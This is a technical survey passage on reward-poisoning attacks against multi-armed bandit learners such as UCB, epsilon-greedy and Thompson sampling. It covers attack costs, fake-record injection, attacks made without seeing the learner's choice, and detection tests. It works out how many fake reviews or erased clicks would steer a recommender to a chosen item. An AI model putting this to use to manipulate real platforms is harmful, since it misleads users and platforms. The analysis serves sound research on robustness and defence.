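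By the end of the run, about T genuine rewards have diluted the fake ones for the target. To keep the target's average a distance ρ above the lowest reward, the attacker needs roughly Tρ/R fake records for it, where R is the width of the reward range. Every other arm's average is at least the lowest reward, so its bonus must stay below about ρ. This takes about 9σ² log T / ρ² records for each of the other K − 1 arms. A small ρ makes the first requirement cheap and the second expensive. The sum is smallest when ρ is of order (K log T / T)^(1/3), and the total is then of order

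T^(2/3) (K log T)^(1/3).

Zeng and colleagues prove a lower bound, to leading order, on the number of fake records an attack of this kind needs, and they give an attack that matches it. For two articles, with clicks as rewards and a million rounds, their formula gives about 59,000 fake records.

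## Does the attacker need to know which algorithm is running?

Each attack described so far is designed for one learner, so an attacker who misidentifies the learner may fail or have to change the rewards far more than necessary. Liu and Shroff propose an online attack that requires no knowledge of the learner's rule and that they say works against any learner with logarithmic regret. The attack does well in simulations, but its proof has a gap, and against UCB the total change to the rewards grows faster than their theorem allows.

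### What the earlier attacks take from the learner

The attack on epsilon-greedy relies on the learner exploiting the arm with the highest recorded average. The attack on UCB also relies on the learner's exploration bonus, 3σ√(log t / N_i). Against UCB, the noise level σ therefore determines both the attacker's confidence radius and how strongly the learner explores. Zuo fits the margin even more closely to the learner, using 3σ exp(N_i) for UCB and a different formula for Thompson sampling.

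An attack designed for one algorithm can fail badly against the other. The attack rule for epsilon-greedy leaves UCB pulling a better arm in about 16% of rounds, as calculated earlier. Zuo's rule for UCB does even worse against epsilon-greedy, which keeps exploring an arm however low its average falls. In the earlier example with σ = 0.1, epsilon-greedy explored the better arm about 74 times in a million rounds. By the last of those pulls, Zuo's rule would require a margin of 0.3 × e^74, or about 4 × 10³¹.

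### The adaptive attack

Liu and Shroff call their method "adaptive attack by constant estimation", or ACE. It builds on the constant attack, which succeeds if the attacker subtracts more than each arm's gap. The attacker estimates the gap from the pre-attack rewards and updates the estimate at every pull. When the learner pulls a non-target arm i, the attacker subtracts

α_t = max{ μ̂⁰_i(t) − μ̂_K(t) + β(N_i(t)) + β(N_K(t)), 0 }.

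The difference between the two averages estimates the gap. The two confidence radii allow for arm i's average being too low and the target's being too high. If the confidence guarantee holds,

μ_i − μ_K < μ̂⁰_i(t) − μ̂_K(t) + β(N_i(t)) + β(N_K(t)).

The attacker therefore always subtracts more than the true gap, because underestimating the gap could leave arm i as the best arm. The excess only increases the total change to the rewards. To use the formula, the attacker needs σ, K, δ and at least one reward from the target arm, but not the learner's rule or recorded averages.

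With two arms, a gap of 1, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first perturbation averages 1.62 when each arm has been pulled once. After 100 pulls of the non-target arm and 10,000 of the target, the perturbation averages about 1.06.

Theorem 4 of Liu and Shroff assumes that δ is below 1/2 and that the learner's regret is O(log T) with probability at least 1 − δ. It concludes that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the learner pulls the target T − o(T) times and the attack cost is

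O( Σ_{i≠K} (Δ_i + 4β(1)) log T ).

The proof first bounds each perturbation by Δ_i + 2β(N_i) + 2β(N_K). Each radius appears twice because the attacker deliberately adds it once and the estimate may be too high by the same amount. Replacing both radii with their largest value, β(1), gives the 4β(1) in the theorem. In the example, 4β(1) is 1.25, which is larger than the gap itself. This bound is very conservative because the radii soon shrink.

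### The gap in the proof

The proof for the constant attack applies the learner's regret guarantee to an altered problem in which each arm has a fixed reward distribution. Liu and Shroff say that "the same argument" covers ACE. But ACE's perturbations shrink as the estimates improve, so the altered rewards do not come from one fixed distribution per arm, and a guarantee for fixed distributions does not apply. Liu and Shroff do not discuss this problem.

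Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2020) object in *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* that a learner with low regret on a stationary problem, where the reward distributions stay fixed, may not keep its regret low when the distributions change.

The argument fails for a learner that runs UCB while each arm's rewards look stable but switches permanently to random choices if it finds strong evidence of drift. With a strict enough test for drift, this learner would keep logarithmic regret on every fixed problem. It could still switch to random choices when ACE's shrinking perturbations made the rewards drift.

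Ordinary UCB also contradicts the theorem. Suppose that arm i has a higher true mean than the target and that UCB pulls it at most C log t times, for some constant C. Its bonus then stays above 3σ/√C. But UCB keeps pulling the arm, so the attacker's estimates improve and the perturbations approach the true gap. The arm's recorded average therefore approaches the target's, and the distance between them eventually falls below the bonus. UCB then keeps pulling the arm until the count exceeds C log t. Since this holds for every C, the number of pulls grows faster than log T. Each pull adds about Δ_i to the attack cost, so the attack cost also grows faster than log T.

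The actual growth rate follows from comparing the bonus with the accumulated perturbations. For large n, the radius β(n) is close to 2σ√(log n / n), and its average over the first n pulls is about twice that. ACE therefore leaves arm i's recorded average about 4σ√(log N_i / N_i) below the target's. The target's own bonus and radius are negligible by comparison, so UCB pulls arm i again when

3σ√(log t / N_i) > 4σ√(log N_i / N_i).

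This holds until N_i is roughly t^(9/16). Noise does not change the exponent, because the typical error in an average of n rewards is about σ/√n, which becomes small relative to the radius. The attack still succeeds, since T^(9/16)/T goes to zero as T grows, but the attack cost is not logarithmic.

A UCB learner that explores more can defeat ACE. Suppose there are two arms and the learner's bonus is 6σ√(log t / N_i). The same comparison, now including the target's bonus and radius, shows that the learner gives the better arm about 4% of all pulls in the long run. Such a learner still has logarithmic regret on fixed problems. The coefficient is also plausible, since the UCB rule that Rangi and colleagues analyse has a bonus of about 5.7σ√(log t / N_i) when rewards are clicks.

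ACE is much more reliable against epsilon-greedy, because the attacker only has to keep the target's average highest. The shrinking radii put the other arm's average about six standard errors below the target's after 10 pulls, and more than eight below after 100. Mistakes in exploitation rounds should therefore be very rare, and with a 1/t schedule the attack cost should be logarithmic.

### What the simulations found

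Liu and Shroff compared ACE with Jun and colleagues' two attacks. They used two arms with normally distributed rewards, σ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and gaps of 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and ran 100 trials of 100,000 rounds. Epsilon-greedy explored at rate 1/t, and the dedicated attack on UCB used a margin of 0.1. With a gap of 1, ACE made all the learners they tested pull the target arm in most rounds.

Against epsilon-greedy, ACE's total perturbation was slightly larger than the dedicated attack's. The learner pulls the non-target arm about 6.3 times, so with a gap of 1 the expected total is about 8.3 for ACE and 6.4 for the dedicated attack. ACE's total is larger because it adds a new noise allowance each time, whereas the dedicated attack uses any earlier surplus to reduce the next perturbation. This difference of about 2 does not depend on the gap, so with a gap of 0.2 ACE's total should be roughly twice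 the dedicated attack's.

ACE changed rewards by a much larger total than the dedicated attack on UCB because the dedicated attack always keeps the other arm's average reward at least 0.1 below the target's, whereas under ACE this gap keeps shrinking. The earlier noiseless example, in which the target always gives 0 and the other arm always gives 1, shows the difference. In the ACE case, the learner pulls the target first.

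| Rounds | Non-target pulls under ACE | Cost of ACE | Cost of the dedicated attack, margin 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | 34 | 3.45 |
| 100,000 | 130 | 140 | 3.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 570 | 600 | 130 |

After 130 pulls, ACE leaves the other arm's average only 0.086 below the target's, and after 570 pulls the gap is about 0.045. The attack cost rises roughly fourfold with each tenfold increase in the horizon, whereas logarithmic growth would raise it by only a fifth to a quarter.

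The dedicated attack appears to need especially little total change to the rewards at 100,000 rounds because UCB has not yet returned to the other arm. With noise, UCB returns sooner in some runs, so the average total change in the simulations would have been higher than 3.45. Liu and Shroff describe the total change under ACE as generally bounded by O(log T), but 100,000 rounds are too few to establish a growth rate.

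They also ran ACE against Thompson sampling, and it needed a smaller total change to the rewards than against UCB. They suggest that this is because Thompson sampling settles on the apparently best arm faster. They don't give a separate proof for Thompson sampling.

### Restoring a margin

The simplest repair for UCB is to add a fixed margin ξ to ACE's estimate before taking the maximum with zero. With the confidence guarantee, arm i's recorded average is then less than μ_K − ξ + β(N_i). For large t, the radius is no larger than the bonus, and the usual UCB argument limits the learner to about

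36σ² log t / ξ²

pulls of arm i. This is the ordinary bound for an arm that is worse than the best by ξ. The proof works directly with the recorded averages, so it does not need the rewards to come from fixed distributions, and the attack cost is logarithmic again.

It is still hard to choose the margin ξ without knowing which algorithm the learner runs. In the earlier example, with a gap of 1, σ = 0.1 and a million rounds, a margin of 1.115 gives an attack cost of only about 2.7 against UCB, because the first perturbation keeps the learner away from the non-target arm for the whole run. Against epsilon-greedy with 74 non-target pulls, the same margin raises ACE's attack cost from about 84 to 165, compared with about 75 for the dedicated attack. An attacker unsure which of the two algorithms it faces could use the large margin, but in the worse case the attack cost would be roughly twice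 what is necessary.

Rangi and colleagues restore a margin by subtracting twice the estimated gap, which puts a better arm at least Δ_i below the target. The margin shrinks as the gap shrinks, and their cost bound grows. Their proof for general learners still relies on a regret bound that assumes fixed reward distributions, even though the distributions change.

Garcelon and colleagues tested a version of ACE on learners that take each user's features into account. They ran four such learners for a million rounds on each of 40 random problems, and each chose the target more than 99.4% of the time on average. Their version lowers the other arms' rewards to 78% of a cautious estimate of the target's value, a margin that the original lacks. The results show that learners can adapt to changing rewards in practice, but the experiments did not test ACE without a margin.

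They also state that ACE without a margin has logarithmic attack cost against LinUCB, a relative of UCB for rewards that depend linearly on user features. This is consistent with the calculation above because, in their version of LinUCB, the factor that scales an arm's bonus depends on how many times the learner has pulled that arm, not on log t, so the bonus does not keep growing while the arm goes unpulled.

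### Attacks that do not depend on the learner's rule

An attacker can target any learner with logarithmic regret by making the poisoned rewards stationary. Garcelon and colleagues do this by replacing every non-target reward with independent mean-zero noise, in a setting where every arm's true mean is positive. Rangi and colleagues set these rewards to zero. Against a learner with the usual logarithmic regret bound, their attack requires total corruption of at most order (K − 1) log T / μ_K². With either method, the attacker doesn't need to know which algorithm is running, but does need to know a value below the target arm's mean.

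An attacker that faces many learners in turn can use the early ones to estimate the environment and then attack the later ones. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, study this for learners whose choices also affect the situations they meet next. The attacker gives the early learners coin-flip rewards, which make them explore widely, and records the genuine rewards. It then applies one fixed perturbation to all later learners, chosen to make the target behaviour best by a set margin in every environment consistent with the data. Each later learner faces a fixed problem, so the learner's performance guarantee applies. Because the method needs early learners for estimation, it is not available to an attacker facing a single learner.

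To use Ma and Zhou's attack against learners such as Exp3, whose guarantees allow rewards to change over time, the attacker needs to know only the learner's regret rate. Ma and Zhou also prove that no attack designed to work against every learner in this class can make the total change to the rewards grow more slowly. This total grows at least as fast as √T, much faster than the logarithmic growth for attacks on learners that assume fixed distributions.

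## What happens when rewards are bounded or the attacker's access is limited?

The attacks so far assume an attacker that can change a reward by any amount, act in every round, see which arm the learner pulled before acting, and lower rewards as well as raise them. The proofs use all four assumptions. The attacker can always make the perturbation its rule requires only if rewards have no lower limit. The induction showing that the target stays ahead requires the attacker to act whenever a non-target pull would break the rule, because one missed pull can let that arm overtake the target. The size of each perturbation depends on the pulled arm and its reward, so the attacker must see both. The total perturbation stays small because the attacker changes only the rewards of arms the learner has mostly abandoned, and it does so by lowering them.

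If any one of the first three assumptions fails, an attack can often still succeed, but it requires more manipulation of the rewards. If the attacker cannot lower the best arm's rewards, no attack can succeed against UCB, epsilon-greedy or Thompson sampling.

### Rewards with a lowest value

When rewards are clicks, an attacker can only turn a rival article's clicks into non-clicks. No article's average can fall below 0, so the target's lead cannot exceed its own click rate, which is 0.10 on the news site. Jun and colleagues' epsilon-greedy rule requires the other articles' averages to be 2β(N_K) below the target's, a gap that stays above 0.10 until the learner has shown the target about 4,400 times.

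The attack of Rangi and colleagues, which replaces every non-target reward with 0, avoids the problem because it needs no estimates. The gap between the target's mean reward and that of every other arm is then exactly μ_K. Dividing the usual regret bound by this gap shows that the expected number of altered rounds is at most on the order of (K − 1) log T / μ_K², the same as the earlier bound on the total perturbation.

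The count is even lower when rewards are clicks, because the attacker doesn't need to change a non-click. On the news site, UCB would show each of the other two articles about 2,800 times in a million rounds, and the attacker would erase about 1,400 clicks. With epsilon-greedy, once the target has one recorded click, its average stays above 0 while the others stay at 0, so the learner picks the target in every exploitation round. With the schedule 1,800/t, exploration still shows each of the other articles about 4,400 times, and the attacker erases about 2,200 clicks.

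The lower limit of about log T for attacks on UCB, explained earlier, holds because UCB must make certain pulls regardless of the rewards it receives. With three arms, the proof guarantees these pulls from about round 36,000 on. Rangi and colleagues extend the limit to attackers whose total change to the rewards is small only on average. If the expected total is at most (log T)^(1−ε), then by Markov's inequality the probability that the actual total exceeds (log T)^(1−ε/2) shrinks to zero. UCB's regret therefore still grows more slowly than T.

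The factor 1/μ_K² has a large effect when the target arm has a low mean reward. The table shows results for the news site over a million rounds when the target's click rate is below 0.10 and the attacker erases every click on the other two articles. The figures are calculated from the pull counts at which UCB's three indices are equal, and they ignore random variation in the clicks.

| Target's click rate | Showings of each other article | Clicks erased | Target's share of showings |
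|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,800 | 1,400 | 99.4% |
| 0.03 | 24,000 | 12,000 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 116,000 | 58,000 | 77% |
| 0.003 | 257,000 | 129,000 | 49% |
| 0 | 333,000 | 167,000 | 33% |

For any fixed click rate above 0, the attack succeeds over a long enough horizon. At a rate of 0, the three articles look identical to the learner, and erasing clicks cannot make the target look better than the other two.

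### Adding false records

Zeng, He and colleagues object that few real attackers could overwrite rewards. In a restaurant app, for example, an outsider cannot change other customers' ratings but can register fake accounts and post reviews. In their model, called fake data injection, the attacker cannot alter genuine rewards and can only add records, each containing an arm and a reward within the valid range. The learner treats a false record like a real one, so the record changes the arm's average reward, raises its pull count and advances the round counter.

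This attacker is weaker than the original one in most ways, but it can add a record about any arm, whether or not the learner has just pulled it. Zeng, He and colleagues measure the size of an attack both by the number of false records and by the total distance between the false rewards and the true means of their arms. An attack succeeds if the learner makes T − o(T) genuine pulls of the target and both measures are o(T).

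The central result is a suppression lemma for UCB. Let δ_0 be a positive number that the attacker chooses, and suppose that in round t

μ̂_i(t) ≤ μ̂_K(t) − 2β(N_K(t)) − 3σδ_0.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, UCB does not pull arm i again until at least round exp(N_i(t) δ_0²).

The target's average can later fall by at most 2β(N_K), so UCB pulls arm i again only if the arm's bonus covers the remaining gap of 3σδ_0. The bonus is 3σ√(log t / N_i), which reaches 3σδ_0 only when log t = N_i δ_0². If arm i has at least log T / δ_0² records, UCB does not pull it for the rest of the run.

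Zuo's attack on UCB records one reward so low that the arm's bonus takes a very long time to make up the difference. An attacker restricted to valid rewards cannot push the average that low, but it can get around this limit by adding false records, because each one increases the count N_i and so shrinks the arm's bonus.

In the basic attack, the attacker waits until arm i has log T / δ_0² records and then adds records with the lowest valid reward, r_min. Write ℓ for the right-hand side of the condition above. Bringing the average down to ℓ takes

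n_i = N_i (μ̂_i − ℓ) / (ℓ − r_min)

false records, which is possible only if ℓ is above r_min. To guarantee this, Zeng, He and colleagues assume that

r_min < μ_K − 3β(1) − 3σδ_0.

Under this assumption, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of false records for arm i is at most of order

(Δ_i + 4β(1) + 3σδ_0) / (μ_K − 3β(1) − 3σδ_0 − r_min) · log T / δ_0²,

and the target receives all but O(log T) of the pulls. The second cost is the number of records for each arm times μ_i − r_min, so it is logarithmic too.

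A further theorem gives the same bounds when the attacker can add only a few records at a time and must wait between batches, but its proof has a gap. The waiting time depends on the square of how far arm i's average is below the target's lower limit, so the formula gives the same wait when the average is that far above the limit. A small first batch usually leaves a better arm above the target, so UCB may return to that arm before the next batch arrives.

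The assumption on r_min is also very strong. With ten arms, σ = 1/2 and δ = 0.05, the term 3β(1) is about 5.4, so no click rate can satisfy the assumption. Zeng, He and colleagues point out that the attack needs only a weaker condition, which replaces 3β(1) with 2β(N_K) and has to hold only when the attacker adds the records. Click rates can satisfy this condition if the learner has enough data on the target. On the news site, the learner would not have enough, because the target would need about 4,400 showings before 2β(N_K) fell below its click rate, and undisturbed UCB shows it only about 700 times in a million rounds. The learner tries a worse target less often, which leaves the attacker less certain of its mean.

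Epsilon-greedy explores at random, so the suppression lemma does not apply, and the attacker has to keep outweighing genuine rewards from the other arms. Holding the first article's average at 0.10 takes two false non-clicks for every genuine showing, and the second article takes one. With about 4,400 exploration showings of each in a million rounds, the attacker needs about 13,000 false records, before allowing for noise. An attacker who could overwrite rewards would erase about 2,200 clicks. Zeng, He and colleagues add that genuine feedback on arms the learner did not choose would dilute the false records in the same way. If such feedback arrives at a steady rate, the attack cost may grow in proportion to T.

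### What the fake-data experiments found

Zeng, He and colleagues tested UCB on ten films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, with each rating reduced to 0 or 1. The target was the least popular film, δ_0 was 0.2, and they ran 20 trials at each horizon. At a million rounds, UCB chose the target 99.68% of the time under both the basic attack and the small-batch version. The remaining 0.32% is close to what the waiting period implies, since 346 records for each of the nine other films make up 0.31% of a million rounds. When they added the same false records at random times, UCB chose the target only 0.02% of the time.

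These attacks probably did not use only valid ratings. With false ratings no lower than 0, the formula for n_i requires at least 148 records for each film, even if the target's mean were 1 and the attacker knew it exactly. The second version added at most ten at a time, and adding ten zeros to 346 ratings lowers their average by less than 3%. Yet UCB never returned to a film after its first batch. The false rewards probably went far below 0, in which case the test does not show that the attack works with real ratings.

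A test on Thompson sampling has the same weakness. The genuine rewards were normally distributed, with means from 0.45 to 0.90 and a standard deviation of only 0.05. The learner chose the target 99.99% of the time after an average of about 18 false records. But the attack in this test is triggered when an arm has 14 records. The margin for Thompson sampling is at least 2.2 at that point, so the attack's formula requires false rewards below about −1.7.

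### A target at the bottom of the range

Zeng, Poon and colleagues also consider an attacker who can add false records only before the learner starts. They work out how the attacker should divide these records among the arms when the target's mean is at or near the lowest possible reward. By the earlier calculation, the target needs about Tρ/R records and the other arms together need about 9σ²(K − 1) log T / ρ², where ρ is how far the target's average is above the lowest reward and R is the width of the reward range.

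The first quantity rises in proportion to ρ and the second falls with its square. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives

T/R = 18σ²(K − 1) log T / ρ³,

and multiplying both sides by ρ shows that the first quantity is then exactly twice the second. The cheapest attack therefore puts two thirds of its false records on the target. Zeng, Poon and colleagues prove that, for a target close enough to the bottom, every attack with the lowest possible leading cost must divide its records this way if UCB is to choose the target in essentially every round.

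For the news site and a million rounds, their construction uses about 53,000 false clicks for the target and 10,000 false non-clicks for each of the other articles. This keeps the target's average near 0.05 even if no real user ever clicks on it. The total of 73,000 false records is about 50 times the number of clicks that an attacker with access in every round would erase. If the learner's genuine starting data already show that the target's mean is at least ε above the lowest possible reward, for some fixed ε, the number of false records needed falls to order K log T / ε², and only one of them is for the target.

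The experiments again used MovieLens, but counted a rating of four stars or more as 1 and anything lower as 0. The target was the film *Glitter*, whose mean reward was 11/669, or 1.6%. With ten films and a million rounds, UCB chose *Glitter* in every round after deployment in every trial. By the formula, this attack needs about 124,000 false records. Zeng, Poon and colleagues also ran an attack that lowers the reward on every non-target pull as far as the range allows. Under that attack, UCB still chose other films in nearly half the rounds. The calculation used for the table above gives 48%.

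The ranking of the two learners also changes near the bottom of the range. When rewards are unbounded, the attack cost grows more slowly for UCB than for epsilon-greedy. Here it grows as T^(2/3) for UCB, apart from a logarithmic factor, but only as √(T log T) when the general attack of Zeng, Poon and colleagues is used against epsilon-greedy with a 1/t exploration schedule and a fixed number of arms. Epsilon-greedy compares averages without an exploration bonus, so a much smaller lead keeps it on the target when it exploits. The constant factor in its attack cost depends on how much it explores, and in a run of a million rounds that factor can outweigh the slower growth.

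### Acting without seeing the learner's choice

*Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy, 2021) studies an attacker that cannot see which arm the learner pulls. In each round the environment draws a reward between 0 and 1 for every arm, and the attacker must fix its changes to all of them before the learner picks one. Much of the research on robust learners assumes this weak kind of attacker. The paper measures an attack by the number of rounds in which it changes any reward, whether or not the learner receives that reward. By that measure, the attacks of Jun and colleagues would have to change rewards in every round against a randomised learner. UCB, however, is deterministic, so an attacker who knows its past pulls and rewards can work out its next choice.

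The attack alters only the first C_1 + C_2 rounds. For the first C_1 rounds, the attacker sets every reward to 0. All the arms look equally bad, so the learner pulls each about equally often and records many zeros for each. For the next C_2 rounds, the attacker sets the target arm's reward to 1 and keeps the others at 0. Earlier attacks keep the number of non-target pulls low, but this one encourages them at the start so that later genuine rewards cannot easily raise those arms' averages.

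Xu and colleagues use a UCB rule with the bonus √(log T / N_i). An arm that has returned only zeros has an index below μ_K once it has been pulled more than log T / μ_K² times. Pulling all K arms that many times takes about K log T / μ_K² rounds, which is the order of the attack cost in their theorem. With probability at least 1 − 1/T, the learner pulls the target arm in all but O(K log T / μ_K²) rounds. Thompson sampling has a bound of the same order.

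Against epsilon-greedy with a fixed exploration rate ε, the attack requires total corruption of order Tε/μ_K + K, up to logarithmic factors, because the early zeros must outweigh all the genuine rewards from later exploration. The attack succeeds only if the learner chooses a rate that shrinks as the horizon grows. For example, a rate of T^(−1/3) requires corruption of order T^(2/3).

They simulated the attack for 50,000 rounds on two arms with means 0.9 and 0.8, and targeted the second. The formula 2 log T / μ_K² gives 33.8, and they set C_1 to 34 and C_2 to 66 for UCB and Thompson sampling. After those 100 altered rounds, both learners almost never pulled the better arm again. Epsilon-greedy needed 300 altered rounds. The case was easy because the target's mean was high and close to the best. On the news site, with the wider bonus of 1.5√(log t / N_i), the first stage alone would take about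 9,300 of a million rounds.

The initial version of the attack requires the attacker to know the true means. Xu and colleagues show that the attacker can instead estimate the target arm's mean, μ_K, from genuine rewards during the first stage, with an attack cost of the same order. However, μ_K still can't be too close to 0. Zeng, Poon and colleagues calculate that the attack cost against UCB is no longer sublinear once μ_K falls to order √(K log T / T).

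Xu and colleagues also prove a more general result about learners that choose arms using only each arm's average reward and pull count, and that prefer higher averages. If such a learner has sublinear regret without an attack, a weak attacker can cause linear regret on at least one problem by altering o(T) rounds.

Unlike these learners, Exp3 withstands the weak attacker, as Xu and colleagues note. Its regret guarantee holds for any sequence of rewards, including altered ones. Changing the rewards in C rounds can add at most 2C to the regret measured on the genuine rewards, so o(T) altered rounds cannot make that regret linear. Ma and Zhou's successful attack on Exp3, described earlier, depends on seeing the pulled arm. Without that information, their attacker would have to prepare changes in nearly every round.

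### Raising rewards only

An attacker who can only raise rewards faces a much harder task. The relevant theorem, in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, requires only that nobody lowers the best arm's rewards. The attacker may do anything to the inferior arms, within a budget. Let d_i be the amount by which arm i's mean falls short of the best arm's, and B_i the limit on the total change to arm i's rewards. UCB's expected number of pulls of arm i is then at most

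max( 3B_i / d_i , 81σ² log T / d_i² ) + 3.

The proof divides the shortfall d_i into thirds. After 3B_i/d_i pulls of arm i, the attacker's changes can raise the arm's average by no more than d_i/3. After 81σ² log T / d_i² pulls, the arm's bonus has shrunk to d_i/3. The learner can then choose arm i over the best arm only if chance errors in the averages account for the remaining d_i/3, which is rare. Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy with a 1/t schedule have similar bounds with different constants.

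Once the budget term is the larger of the two, each additional pull of the target therefore requires at least d_K/3 more change in rewards on average. To get T − o(T) pulls, the attacker must change rewards by a total proportional to T, which rules out a successful attack. On the news site, an attacker with a raise-only budget of 6,200 could get the target shown at most 93,000 times in a million. Getting it shown 97% of the time would take a budget of at least 65,000.

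In the fake-data attack near the bottom of the range, the target's average has to rise much less because the attacker also holds the other arms down. The target needs an average of only about 0.05, whereas it would need almost 0.30 if the attacker left the best article's average at 0.30.

Simulations of three arms with means of 5, 8 and 10 and σ = 1 agree with the theorem. Over 10,000 rounds, the regret of all three learners rose roughly in proportion to the budget of the two inferior arms, and Thompson sampling did best. Giving the best arm a budget as well made little difference, because the learner pulls that arm so often that the extra reward soon has little effect on its average.

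Under these results, platforms are better protected when sellers can promote their own products but cannot change their rivals' ratings. Fake accounts remove that protection, since a false one-star review of the best restaurant lowers its average directly.

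## Can the learner detect the tampering or limit the damage?

UCB and epsilon-greedy treat every recorded reward as genuine. A more careful learner can check whether an arm's rewards still look like draws from one distribution, or allow for tampering when it compares arms. These measures catch the 2018 attacks in simulations and limit the harm that an attacker with a modest budget can do. But a strong attacker, who sees which arm the learner pulled before changing the reward, still needs only a small budget to mislead a learner that does well when nobody attacks it.

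### Checking an arm's rewards for consistency

The 2018 attacks move an arm's recorded average further than chance would. Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, turn this into a test. After every round, the learner draws an interval around each arm's recorded average,

( μ̂_i − β(N_i), μ̂_i + β(N_i) ),

where β is the same confidence radius that the attacker uses. The learner keeps the intervals from all earlier rounds. If the intervals of any arm ever have no point in common, it raises an alarm. This is a test of homogeneity, an idea the paper takes from a 1982 article by Buishand on rainfall records.

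Without an attack, with probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's true mean lies inside all of that arm's intervals, so the intervals share at least that point. The probability of a false alarm at any time during the run is therefore at most δ. The test does not change which arms the learner pulls, so it adds no regret unless an alarm sounds.

Suppose a learner has two arms, with a noise level of 0.1 and δ = 0.05. It pulls the better arm and records an unaltered reward of 1. The confidence radius is 0.31, so the interval runs from 0.69 to 1.31. On the second pull, the 2018 attack on UCB, with a margin of 0.1, lowers the arm's average to about −0.7. The radius for two rewards is 0.25, and the new interval runs from −0.98 to −0.47. The two intervals do not overlap, so the learner detects the attack the first time the attacker changes a reward.

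In the earlier worked example, the attack on epsilon-greedy goes undetected slightly longer. After the first pull, the other arm's average is −0.62 and its interval ends at −0.31. After the second, the average is −0.11 and the interval starts at −0.36, so it still overlaps the first interval slightly. After the third, the average is −0.04 and the interval starts at −0.26, above the end of the first, so the alarm sounds. This happens because the attacker's shrinking margin lets the recorded average rise by more than noise could explain.

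Wang, Wang and Wang prove a general result for UCB. Suppose that the learner pulls a non-target arm first and records a reward r_1 that exceeds the target's true mean by more than β(1). Write g for the excess, r_1 − μ_K − β(1), and C for the total change the attacker makes to the rewards. If no alarm sounds, then with probability at least 1 − 1/T³ the learner pulls the target at most

max( 3C/g , 81σ² log T / g² , (π²K/(3δ))^(2/5) )

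times. The test keeps the first arm's average from falling far below r_1 − β(1), which is above the target's mean. An undetected attacker would therefore have to raise the target's rewards, and the bound has almost the same form as the one for an attacker who can only raise rewards. In the example, g is 0.69. Over a million rounds, UCB either pulls the target at most 24 times or the attacker changes the rewards by at least 0.23 per target pull. Holding UCB to the target would take a total change of about 229,000, compared with about 130 when nobody runs the test.

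A similar bound holds for epsilon-greedy with the schedule cK/t and c at least 3. It has larger constants and an allowance for exploration pulls.

An attack that succeeds with high probability over long horizons must therefore trigger the alarm in nearly every run where r_1 is large enough. With a gap of 1 and normal noise of 0.1, r_1 is too small only if it is almost seven standard deviations below its mean. With a gap of 0.3, it is too small more than half the time, so the guarantee is weak. For clicks on the three-article site, β(1) is 1.6, so no first reward can meet the condition and the theorem gives no protection. The paper also identifies conditions under which some attacks escape the test.

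In simulations, Wang, Wang and Wang ran the 2018 attack against UCB with 10 arms for 10,000 rounds and with 30 arms for 20,000 rounds. The noise level was 0.1, and the gap between the first arm and the target ranged from β(1)/8 to 64β(1). The test detected the attack with high probability, and the number of arms and rounds made almost no difference. They suggest that with many arms, some other non-target arm is likely to have a mean far above the target's. When they counted target pulls only up to the alarm, that number was no longer proportional to the horizon.

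The epsilon-greedy test used an unusual exploration rate, 5,000/t in round t with 10 arms, so the learner explored in about 85% of the 10,000 rounds. The results are therefore weak evidence about a learner that mostly exploits.

An alarm does not show which rewards are genuine or what the learner should do next. Wang, Wang and Wang mention restarting the reward estimates but do not settle how the learner should respond. An attacker who still has access can tamper with the new rewards too.

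### Why low regret leaves a learner exposed

Imagine a site with two articles and a learner whose expected regret over T rounds is at most R on every problem without an attack. Consider two possible worlds:

- In world A, readers click on the first article 30% of the time and on the second 10% of the time.
- In world B, they click on the first article 30% of the time and on the second 50% of the time. An attacker erases each click on the second article with probability 0.8, so its recorded click rate is 10%.

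The recorded rewards have the same distribution in both worlds, so the learner behaves the same way in both. In world A, each showing of the second article loses 0.2 clicks on average, so a learner with expected regret at most R shows it at most 5R times on average. By Markov's inequality, the probability that it shows the article more than 10R times is at most 1/2.

In world B, the second article is the better one. With probability at least 1/2, the learner still shows it at most 10R times. The attacker then erases at most 10R clicks, and the learner loses at least 0.2(T − 10R). If R is a vanishing share of T, the attacker's budget is too, but the loss grows in proportion to T.

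The argument uses only the learner's low regret in world A, so it applies to any estimator or exploration rule. In *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2022), He, Zhou and colleagues prove a version for rewards that depend linearly on d features. If a learner's worst-case regret without an attack is R, some attack with a budget of order R/d makes its regret linear. This extends an earlier result of Bogunovic and colleagues for two features. In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Wang, Liu and colleagues state a version for ordinary bandits, where a budget of order R is enough.

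A learner can therefore protect itself only by accepting more regret when there is no attack. If its regret without an attack is of order √T, an attacker needs a budget of at most about √T. To withstand every attack with a budget of order T^(2/3), the learner must accept regret of at least about T^(2/3) on some unattacked problem.

### An attacker who must commit first

The limit is much less severe for the weak attacker from the previous section, who must choose the corruption before the learner draws an arm. In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, this attacker knows each arm's genuine reward and the probability that the learner will pull it. The corruption in a round is the largest change to any arm's reward, whether or not the learner pulls that arm. The total over all rounds is at most C.

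Suppose one of K arms always pays 1 and the others always pay 0. A strong attacker can record a 0 for each of the good arm's first C pulls, so the learner sees only zeros until then. If the good arm is the last one the learner pulls C times, the learner has already wasted at least (K − 1)C pulls on the others. A weak attacker has to set the good arm's reward to 0 in every round, even when the learner pulls another arm. Its budget therefore runs out after C rounds, and a learner that keeps trying all the arms loses little more than C. Wang, Liu and colleagues prove that a strong attacker can inflict regret of order KC on any learner, even one that knows C.

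Lykouris and colleagues use randomness to dilute the weak attacker's changes. Their learner runs several copies of active arm elimination and picks one at random in each round. The copies it picks less often take longer to reach a decision but are harder to corrupt, because a copy that runs with probability p receives on average only a share p of the corruption. If the total corruption is 1,000 and a copy runs once in 1,000 rounds, it receives about one unit, too little to mislead it. When a slow copy drops an arm, the faster copies must drop it as well, so a misled fast copy can't keep pulling a bad arm for long.

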